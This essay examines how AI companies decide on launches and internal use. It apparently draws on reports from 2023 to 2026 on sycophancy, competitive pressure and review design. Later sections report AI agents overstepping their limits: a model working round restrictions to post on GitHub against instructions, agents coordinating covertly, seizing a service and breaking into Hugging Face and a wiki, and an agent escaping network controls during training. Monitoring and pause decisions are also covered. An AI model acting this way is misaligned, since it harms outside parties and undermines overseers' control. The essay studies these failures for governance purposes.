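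The automated evaluations could not resolve the question either, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. A researcher on one of those projects might have recognised what the testers were struggling to describe, so the launch was partly a coordination failure. It was mostly a misjudgement, because the people who approved it knew about the testers' unease and gave it too little weight.

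OpenAI also seems to have considered only two options, launching the update or withholding it. It could have waited a few days while someone turned the complaint into a test, for example by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plan and comparing how much each praised it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Until then it had used its checks for hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In some cases it would invite volunteers to try a model before release. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", after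 not announcing the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The new test should catch the same fault next time. The promise about qualitative signals matters more, because the next fault that nobody has thought to measure will probably also be noticed first as an expert's vague discomfort. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour or how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch. Blocking a launch over any doubt would be too strict, since 54 of the 94 updates that worried the experts in the invented example were not sycophantic. It would make more sense for a doubt to trigger a further test with a short deadline, so that testers could speak up without being certain.

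### How a rival's launch sets the date

After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, citing The New York Times. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for a release. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai recalled Walker's message to them as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards. Google had earlier judged a similar chatbot too risky to release, but it opened Bard to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

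Google scored its products on several measures of readiness. Gennai told her staff that, because of the hurry, a product could launch with less than 100% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias: "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Child safety still required 100%.

Executives hurry because they think the order of launches decides who wins. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that the first company to launch wins in the long run just because it started earlier, and that the gap is sometimes "measured in weeks". He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Anyone who believes this might expect a six-week review to lose the company the whole market. The belief spreads because each launch gives the next company a reason to hurry. Meta employees circulated memos asking for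 faster AI approvals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Semafor reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the new Bing with the words "The race starts today".

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and the company must share information to support that claim.

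The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from a competitor's model, a refusal from ChatGPT mostly inconveniences people with honest reasons to ask. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause nonetheless drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions are looser than they look, because if several companies adopted the same rule, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which could be far below where they began. Each could also say truthfully that its own change made little difference, but five companies that each raised the overall risk by 2% would together raise it by about 10%.

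The clause does not cover the pressure that Google felt in 2023. It does not allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards because a competitor with good safeguards launched first. But nothing in the framework prevents an executive from responding with an earlier launch date, which is what left the GPT-4o testers with a week.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a TIME article. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed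 a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wanted to prepare for it.

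In the July 2026 version of its policy, the latest in the policy's changelog, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

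Anthropic's promises don't cover the situation a race is most likely to produce, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing then, but it has no duty to. The decision needs extra approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the argument about other companies' models plays "a major role" in it. If the argument plays a minor role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and Anthropic only has to explain its reasoning in the Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people making the decision may also judge whether it needs approval.

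### Does competition decide, whatever the rules?

Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If competition determines launch decisions, companies under the same pressure should behave alike whatever their internal rules, and a company should become less careful when a rival launches. If internal organisation determines them, companies under similar pressure should behave differently, and reviewers' objections should fail even when nobody is in a hurry.

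Google's change after ChatGPT's release is the best evidence that competition affects launch decisions. Google had the same AI principles and much the same reviewers in December 2022 as in November, but its leaders were more willing to take risks. Still, it kept the threshold for child safety at 100% while lowering the one for fairness. Both thresholds faced the same pressure, so the difference must have come from what Google was prepared to negotiate.

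Microsoft is a weaker example than it first appears, because it was trying to get ahead of Google and was not responding to a rival's launch. Its ethicists and other employees wrote down their concerns about the planned chatbot around May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, and Nadella decided that summer that the technology was ready. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that the company's commitment "remains steadfast".

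The sycophantic update is the clearest case for blaming internal organisation rather than competition. OpenAI's account mentions no competing launch and no fixed date, and delaying a routine update by a week would have done the company little harm. Competition for users may be why OpenAI cared so much about thumbs ratings, but that kind of competition affects almost everything a company does, so it cannot explain why one launch went wrong and another did not.

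Anthropic's policy only partly supports the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. The company promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when every close competitor is careful, which is when competition gives it the least reason to cut corners. But it also leaves open the possibility of pausing in other cases, so under its own rules it still has a choice when competition is stronger. Executives have a reason to exaggerate the pressure, since saying they had no choice is more comfortable than admitting they chose the date. Press reports are skewed against the companies, because reviewers who get what they asked for rarely call a journalist, so cases in which a company listened are probably missing.

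On this evidence, competition has the most influence over the launch date, and so over how long reviewers have, while the company's own rules determine what an objection can achieve in that time. Google could have matched ChatGPT's pace and still left the two reviewers' recommendation in the document. Leaving it in would have delayed Bard only if the senior leaders had read it and agreed.

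## Do more reviewers make a launch safer, or only slower?

More reviewers make a launch safer when all of them must agree, each has evidence that the others lack, and none of them checks less carefully because others are checking too. When these conditions fail, extra reviewers mostly add delay, and three reviewers can approve more unsafe launches than one careful reviewer would.

### Everyone must agree, or anyone may proceed

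In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. They assumed that reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and compared ways of combining the reviewers' verdicts. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy, Sah and Stiglitz's term for a decentralised organisation, one approval is enough.

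Suppose three reviewers judge launches independently, and each blocks an unsafe launch with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If all three must approve, an unsafe launch passes 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and a safe one 72.9% (0.9³). If one approval is enough, a launch is stopped only when all three block it, so an unsafe launch passes 78.4% of the time (1 − 0.6³) and a safe one 99.9% (1 − 0.1³). The table also covers a single reviewer and a majority vote, and applies each rule to 100 proposed launches, 10 of them unsafe.

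| Rule | Unsafe launches that pass | Safe launches that pass | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 90% | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| All three must agree | 6.4% | 72.9% | 0.6 | 24.4 |
| Two of three must agree | 35.2% | 97.2% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Any one of three may proceed | 78.4% | 99.9% | 7.8 | 0.1 |

A majority vote releases fewer unsafe systems and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimous approval prevents about three more unsafe releases than a majority vote but blocks about 22 more safe systems, so it is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe system does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The ratio is surely far higher for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it may well be lower for a chatbot with an irritating tone.

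In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size. They found that a committee should require more approvals when the proposals it receives are worse or a bad one would do more damage. If members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as their judgement improves. A company with poor tests therefore has more reason to require unanimous approval than one with better tests, which can let a launch proceed over one objection.

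Requiring unanimous approval becomes very restrictive in a large group. With ten reviewers like those in the example, an unsafe launch would pass about once in 10,000 attempts, but a safe one would pass only 35% of the time. In practice, a product team whose launch is rejected will usually change something and try again, so the rule blocks fewer safe launches than these figures suggest, but also stops fewer unsafe ones. If a team could resubmit an unsafe system unchanged to the same three reviewers, and they judged it afresh each time, the system would have an 18% chance of approval within three attempts.

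### When reviewers share their evidence

The 6.4% figure is correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three follow the same evaluation, and it detects 60% of unsafe systems, the other 40% pass, as they would with one reviewer. If the reviewers follow the shared evaluation in half of cases and judge independently in the other half, about 23% of unsafe systems pass.

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are only partly independent of one another, because they work in different parts of the company but all read the same Capabilities Report. If a test cannot detect a danger, adding members who rely on that test will not help. The only warning about OpenAI's sycophantic update came from testers who used a different method.

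Voting also discards information. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each reviewer reports only approval or disapproval, because sharing everything would take too long. Suppose one proposed launch in ten is unsafe, and each of three reviewers has a mild doubt that is twice as likely to arise with an unsafe system as with a safe one. Each reviewer, knowing only their own doubt, would put the risk at 18% and might approve. But if the doubts arose independently, together they imply a risk of 47%. The reviewers could discover this by comparing their reasons before voting. Writing those reasons down first would help, since a confident speaker can otherwise sway the rest.

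Reviewers may also work less hard because they expect others to check. In the example, one reviewer's check changes the outcome only when the other two miss the danger, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A reviewer who cares about preventing harm therefore has about a sixth as much reason to look closely as someone reviewing alone. If all three become less careful and each blocks only 20% of unsafe launches, 51.2% of unsafe launches pass (0.8³), compared with 40% under one careful reviewer. Three reviewers stop more unsafe launches than one careful reviewer only if each blocks more than about 26% of them.

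Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that error rates may depend on how an organisation is arranged, but they mostly treat the rates as fixed. The drop to 20% is an assumption, and reviewers might reverse the drop themselves. When the others each block only 20%, a reviewer's own check decides the outcome in 64% of cases, which is a good reason to take more care. But reviewers have this reason only if they know how little their colleagues are doing, and a signature doesn't show how much work went into the review.

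### How long the extra reviews take

Suppose each review takes a week on average, and review lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews finish quickly and a few take much longer. If three reviewers start together, the first finishes after a third of a week on average, the second half a week later and the last a week after that, for a total of about 1.8 weeks. Ten reviewers working at the same time take about 2.9 weeks, so the seven extra reviewers add only about a week.

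Three reviewers working one after another take three weeks, and ten take ten. Sah and Stiglitz show that a company might accept this delay because later reviewers never see a launch that an earlier one has rejected. In the example, the company needs about 2.6 reviews per proposal instead of 3, which saves 13% of the reviewing work but makes every approved launch wait more than a week longer than if all three reviewed it at once. Sah and Stiglitz add that such delays can do more harm when competitors act in the meantime, as in a race for a patent.

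A fixed launch date makes a large group of reviewers harder to manage. If the launch is a week away, there is a 25% chance that all three reviewers will finish in time, but only a 1% chance that all ten will. A manager would then have to move the date, launch without some of the reviews, or press reviewers to sign before they were ready. Pressure would be the hardest to detect afterwards, because the record would show ten approvals.

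### General Motors' committees

At General Motors, one engineer approved a dangerous ignition switch for the Cobalt and other small cars, and committees then failed for years to deal with it. The key could slip out of the running position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from deploying. According to GM Authority (2014), the eventual recall covered millions of cars.

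GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's specification. A second reviewer with access to the measurements might have rejected it, so the original approval is a point in favour of more reviewers.

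In November 2004, GM engineers took possible fixes for a faulty ignition switch to two committees, but no action followed, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. One committee, known as VAPIR, included engineers from across the vehicle's systems so that they would notice when a fault in one part affected another. In March 2005 it received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). GM had meanwhile told its dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains.

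The engineers investigating the Cobalt at the time did not understand that the airbags would fail. They considered stalling an inconvenience, so the committees debated whether a repair was worth its cost. This fits the definition of a coordination failure, because other people at GM presumably knew when the airbags would switch off. A larger committee would have helped only if one of the extra members knew this and thought to mention it.

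The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed part of this explanation in a letter to Valukas. It said that in May 2004, after a long fight with the regulator, GM's top recall committees had accepted stalling alone as grounds for recalling certain Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles. If the letter is right, GM had already decided that a stall could be a safety defect, and the engineers working on the Cobalt either didn't know this or didn't apply the same standard. The objection deserves some weight because GM had commissioned the report that left this out.

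Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Employees spoke of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, even when the result is plainly bad. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group equally. He argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. GM's records made such judgments difficult. People also have less reason to take care over a decision if they expect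 no one to trace it back to them.

Requiring many approvals also worked against safety at GM because the dangerous cars were already on the road. When several committees must approve a change, disagreement or delay leaves things as they are. This keeps a dangerous system away from the public before launch but keeps it in use afterwards. If three committees must each approve a repair, and each independently approves a good repair 90% of the time, they will reject more than a quarter of good repairs. An AI company that requires several signatures to launch a model should require far fewer to withdraw it.

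Committees were to blame for only some of what went wrong at GM. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger version without changing the part number, which confused later investigators. He later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the old and new switches apart and compared them, but GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette said that the switches had caused more than a dozen deaths and complained that the report held no senior leader responsible.

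### One pressure test and three companies

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP operated the well, Halliburton cemented it, and Transocean owned and ran the rig (Moritis, 2011, *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*). The crew had been preparing to leave the well temporarily and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom had sealed it.

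Before the 2010 Gulf oil spill, workers on the rig ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. The test showed that the seal had failed, but the crewmen and company officials overseeing the work took it for a success, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* (2010). An interim report from the National Academies found that work went ahead even though several repeated tests had given signs that the cement was not an effective barrier. Repeating the test could not protect the rig as long as the people there kept accepting the wrong explanation for the results.

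ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reported that no federal regulation specified how to run the test or what counted as passing. The people on the rig therefore had to agree on a procedure and an interpretation at the same time. If a written rule had defined failure in advance, even the most junior person present could have compared the reading with it and objected. OpenAI sets the scores that would signal danger before it tests a model, which provides a similar safeguard, at least for dangers that a score can measure.

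A shared misreading would be enough to explain the outcome, though each company may also have relaxed because two others were watching. A review needs a different remedy for each cause. A clear standard for passing helps people who misread a test together, but companies that each expect another to do the checking need to agree in writing on which of them will do it.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill blamed "an overall failure of management". Its investigators had earlier rejected the idea that the companies had put greed before safety, but the commission noted that many of the companies' riskier decisions had saved them significant time and money. If that is right, the three companies shared an incentive to finish early as well as a misreading. A reviewer from another company adds little independence if that company also gains from finishing early.

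### A document that several departments approved

Several departments at Meta approved chatbot rules containing a passage that the company later disowned. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what behaviour to accept when building and training the chatbots. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. One example described an eight-year-old's body as a "treasure", The Decoder reported. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it (Taipei Times, 2025, carrying the Reuters story).

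Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the content was "inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office objected that the company had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after the press became involved.

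Meta called the passage an error but, in these statements, did not explain how so many people approved it. They may have read it and found it acceptable, which would make this a shared misjudgement. Or each may have checked only one aspect, with the lawyers considering liability and the engineers considering whether the rules were workable. Some may not have read the passage at all. If four reviewers each read a quarter of a 200-page document closely, choosing the pages independently, the document will have four approvals even though nobody has read about 63 of its pages.

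Before approving a long document or a complex model, each reviewer should therefore state which parts they examined and what question they were answering. Someone should be responsible for comparing these statements and finding what nobody covered. Writing a statement would take each reviewer a few minutes, and it would have made it much easier to tell afterwards whether Meta's chief ethicist had accepted the passage or missed it.

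### When any team can launch alone

Some companies have the opposite problem, where any of several teams can launch the same system without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when each member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on a private judgement, the step will be taken more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and when the step is a bad idea, that person has probably underestimated the harm the most.

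An AI company creates this problem when it gives ten product teams access to a new model and lets each decide whether to offer it to customers. If the model is dangerous and each team has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one team launches it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows that two companies are enough to create the problem.

The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle to discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Within a company, a team that favoured a launch would have to ask why other teams with the same model had held back, and give their judgement some weight. A central release review would achieve much the same by taking the decision away from individual teams.

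The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection also applies inside a company. Wayne Hale's informal request for photographs of the shuttle Columbia was unilateral and might have helped save the crew, and an unnecessary photograph would have done very little harm.

It therefore makes sense to require agreement for a launch but let any reviewer order another test. It is harder to give many people the power to pause a launch. If ten people each had an independent 10% chance of pausing a safe launch, about 65% of safe launches would be paused at least once. The company could tolerate that if each pause lasted two days, but probably not if each lasted a month.

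### Google's long hesitation over LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot for years before ChatGPT appeared. Its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer pushed the company to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to Google Assistant and later offer a public demonstration, but executives repeatedly refused, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*). The team had at first proposed a limited release, like the one OpenAI used for its earlier model GPT-2. Google's leaders rejected it, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (9to5Google, 2023). Google developed the system into LaMDA and tested it with Assistant in 2020, but did not release it as a public product.

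A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. The reviews alone probably do not explain the delay. Press accounts describe executives who refused the launch, and even ten week-long reviews, done one after another, would take only ten weeks. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, cited worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had gone badly wrong.

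The reviews may still have been right about LaMDA's faults. But Google released LaMDA's successor, Bard, quickly once ChatGPT had appeared, which suggests that the executives' attitude had caused the long delay more than the number of reviews had. The quick release also casts doubt on the reviewers' independence. If they all follow the same executives, they may become stricter or more lenient together, and a company that counts them as separate safeguards will overestimate its protection.

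Google's caution could not stop its competitors from launching either. Any one company can launch without the others' agreement, however many reviewers each has. If five companies held equally dangerous systems, and each had three independent reviewers who together let through only 6.4% of unsafe launches, the chance that at least one would release its system would still be about 28%.

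## Who decides when a model is used inside the company before release?

Inside an AI company, the researchers who run an unreleased model and the engineers on call when something goes wrong make many of the decisions about its use. Companies designed most of their release reviews for public launches. By the time such a review begins, staff may have spent weeks using the model to write code, run experiments and attempt tests with its safeguards switched off.

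*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defined internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It argued that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, possibly with fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and would give these systems their most valuable work, including research on the next model. The report said that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their own systems.

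A model that may ignore its instructions can cause an accident even if only a few trusted employees use it. The focus on public release misses this risk because it treats users as the main danger. That focus is understandable, since customers far outnumber staff and some customers will try to misuse the product. Some internal use also has to come before any review based on evidence, because a company learns what a model can do by letting employees use it.

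Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release. They also drew on rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which include limits on access and use inside an organisation. They proposed that AI companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and a separate board to supervise decisions about internal use.

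OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's review before internal use now cover some use of models inside the company before release, but they rely on someone recognising that internal use has begun. A researcher testing an unreleased model may reasonably see the test as collecting evidence for a later decision, even though the model is already acting on real computers.

### A pause that OpenAI's staff could lift

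OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused that access because the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model was working on a public contest that asked entrants to submit results on GitHub. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and submitted them on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their entries. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not have undone it.

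Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be low severity. In its post, OpenAI wrote that "we" paused access and "we" concluded that it could resume, but did not identify who had the authority to make either decision.

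It is clearer who decides in a single session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This is quick, and the user probably understands the task better than anyone else. But OpenAI has also given the decision to the person with the most to gain from continuing, since the user wants the result.

OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment must be combined with limited, monitored use, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The episode supports this, since staff found the problems while few people had access. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

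### Twenty-three days to stop a test

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who authorised the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the test as "routine testing" of hacking ability and does not name the person or committee that decided to run it. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review triggered by public release would not have covered it. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker might achieve, but it can make a model more dangerous during testing than after release.

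The first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. The table, based on OpenAI's account, shows what staff knew and decided at each later stage.

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test, where agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
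| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Engineers had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity linked to the test | Responders investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from running again |
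| 25 July | The investigation had identified the main model responsible | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the test a week after the break-in ended, which was 23 days after the alert that first led responders to the test and about a day after the second alert. OpenAI took longer to shut down the related models, and found and closed one remaining version on 29 July.

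The advice of 27 June looks like a misjudgement, because the responders had already traced the activity to the test and knew about the message board. The word "advised" suggests that someone else could have stopped the run, but OpenAI does not say who. The restart on 7 July looks more like a coordination failure. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance, although their responders had found it ten days earlier. The leaders seem to have treated the July compromise as a software fault that engineers could repair. If they had known how the agents were behaving, they might have asked whether to run them at all.

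Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It learned that it was responsible only in July, and partly by luck. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

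METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, confirmed the scale of the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all the agents from one another.

METR, which evaluates AI models, cannot establish who decided what. OpenAI set the dates METR's investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Its researchers therefore had little material on the June alert, and the only account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

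OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff received an alert in June and let the test continue, so OpenAI's promise to "clarify decision rights" matters more than the monitoring. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart. Responders to the most serious alerts can already end an experiment, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if none of them answers.

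### Similar incidents at other companies

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a series of disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a second Apollo report, traces the year's incidents to internal deployment and says that they involved all the leading AI companies. Its sources include Anthropic's inquiry into three real-world incidents during its hacking tests, a BBC report that Meta had said its AI hacked another company, and a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic and Meta were describing their own systems, while the claim about Google comes from the press.

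It is hard to blame one company's managers when there were so many incidents in one year. The developers all need to find out how well their models can hack, and a realistic test requires giving a model tools and freedom to act. The number of incidents doesn't show whether anyone weighed the danger to outsiders before each test.

Hiring an outside firm to run a test would divide authority further. The contractor might control the computers while the developer controlled access to the model, so the two would need to agree in their contract who monitors the test and who must stop it without waiting for permission.

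Someone must also decide when to tell the people affected. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier that year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The wiki's owners could have protected themselves sooner if one of those employees had been responsible for warning them.

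### Who announced the training pauses, and what ended them

According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. The company restarted its largest training run ten days later under tighter controls, which it said would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%.

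OpenAI gave more than one reason for the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. It also said that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI's own framework required a halt. It is therefore unclear how far the pause was the leaders' choice rather than a rule they were following.

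The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run the same day. It later extended the pause to all other training and testing of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. In its incident report, OpenAI linked the wider pause to the incident in the training run.

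This time OpenAI said in advance that it would end the pause only after verifying that it had closed the gap and doing more adversarial testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. Stated conditions are better than a promise to resume when the company feels ready, because employees and outsiders can later ask whether the company met them.

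OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, having blocked internet access during the training of its frontier models. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI had decided for itself that its condition for restarting was met, and an outside check before the restart might have found some of the same vulnerabilities. The findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since testers can nearly always find something and OpenAI itself had launched the search for weaknesses.

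Anthropic's November pause, which Dario Amodei announced, delays early training until January rather than until a condition is met. A fixed date is easy to verify and reduces the temptation to declare a problem solved early, but the pause could end before Anthropic has fixed whatever worried it.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, hours to stop

The September incident was an early test of OpenAI's new rules. Its monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review the alert three minutes later, and the run ended about two and a half hours after that. The automatic shutdown had failed, so staff had to stop it by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

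If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms applied to this alert, staff were about two hours late. They may have spent that time deciding whether to stop the run, in which case a clear decision right would help, or working out how to stop it, in which case a working off switch would help.

Pistillo and colleagues use this incident to show how far people have fallen behind the agents they supervise. They call the transfer of AI research to AI agents "Handoff", and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The transfer of the work itself is well advanced. Anthropic says that by November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging, and OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work.

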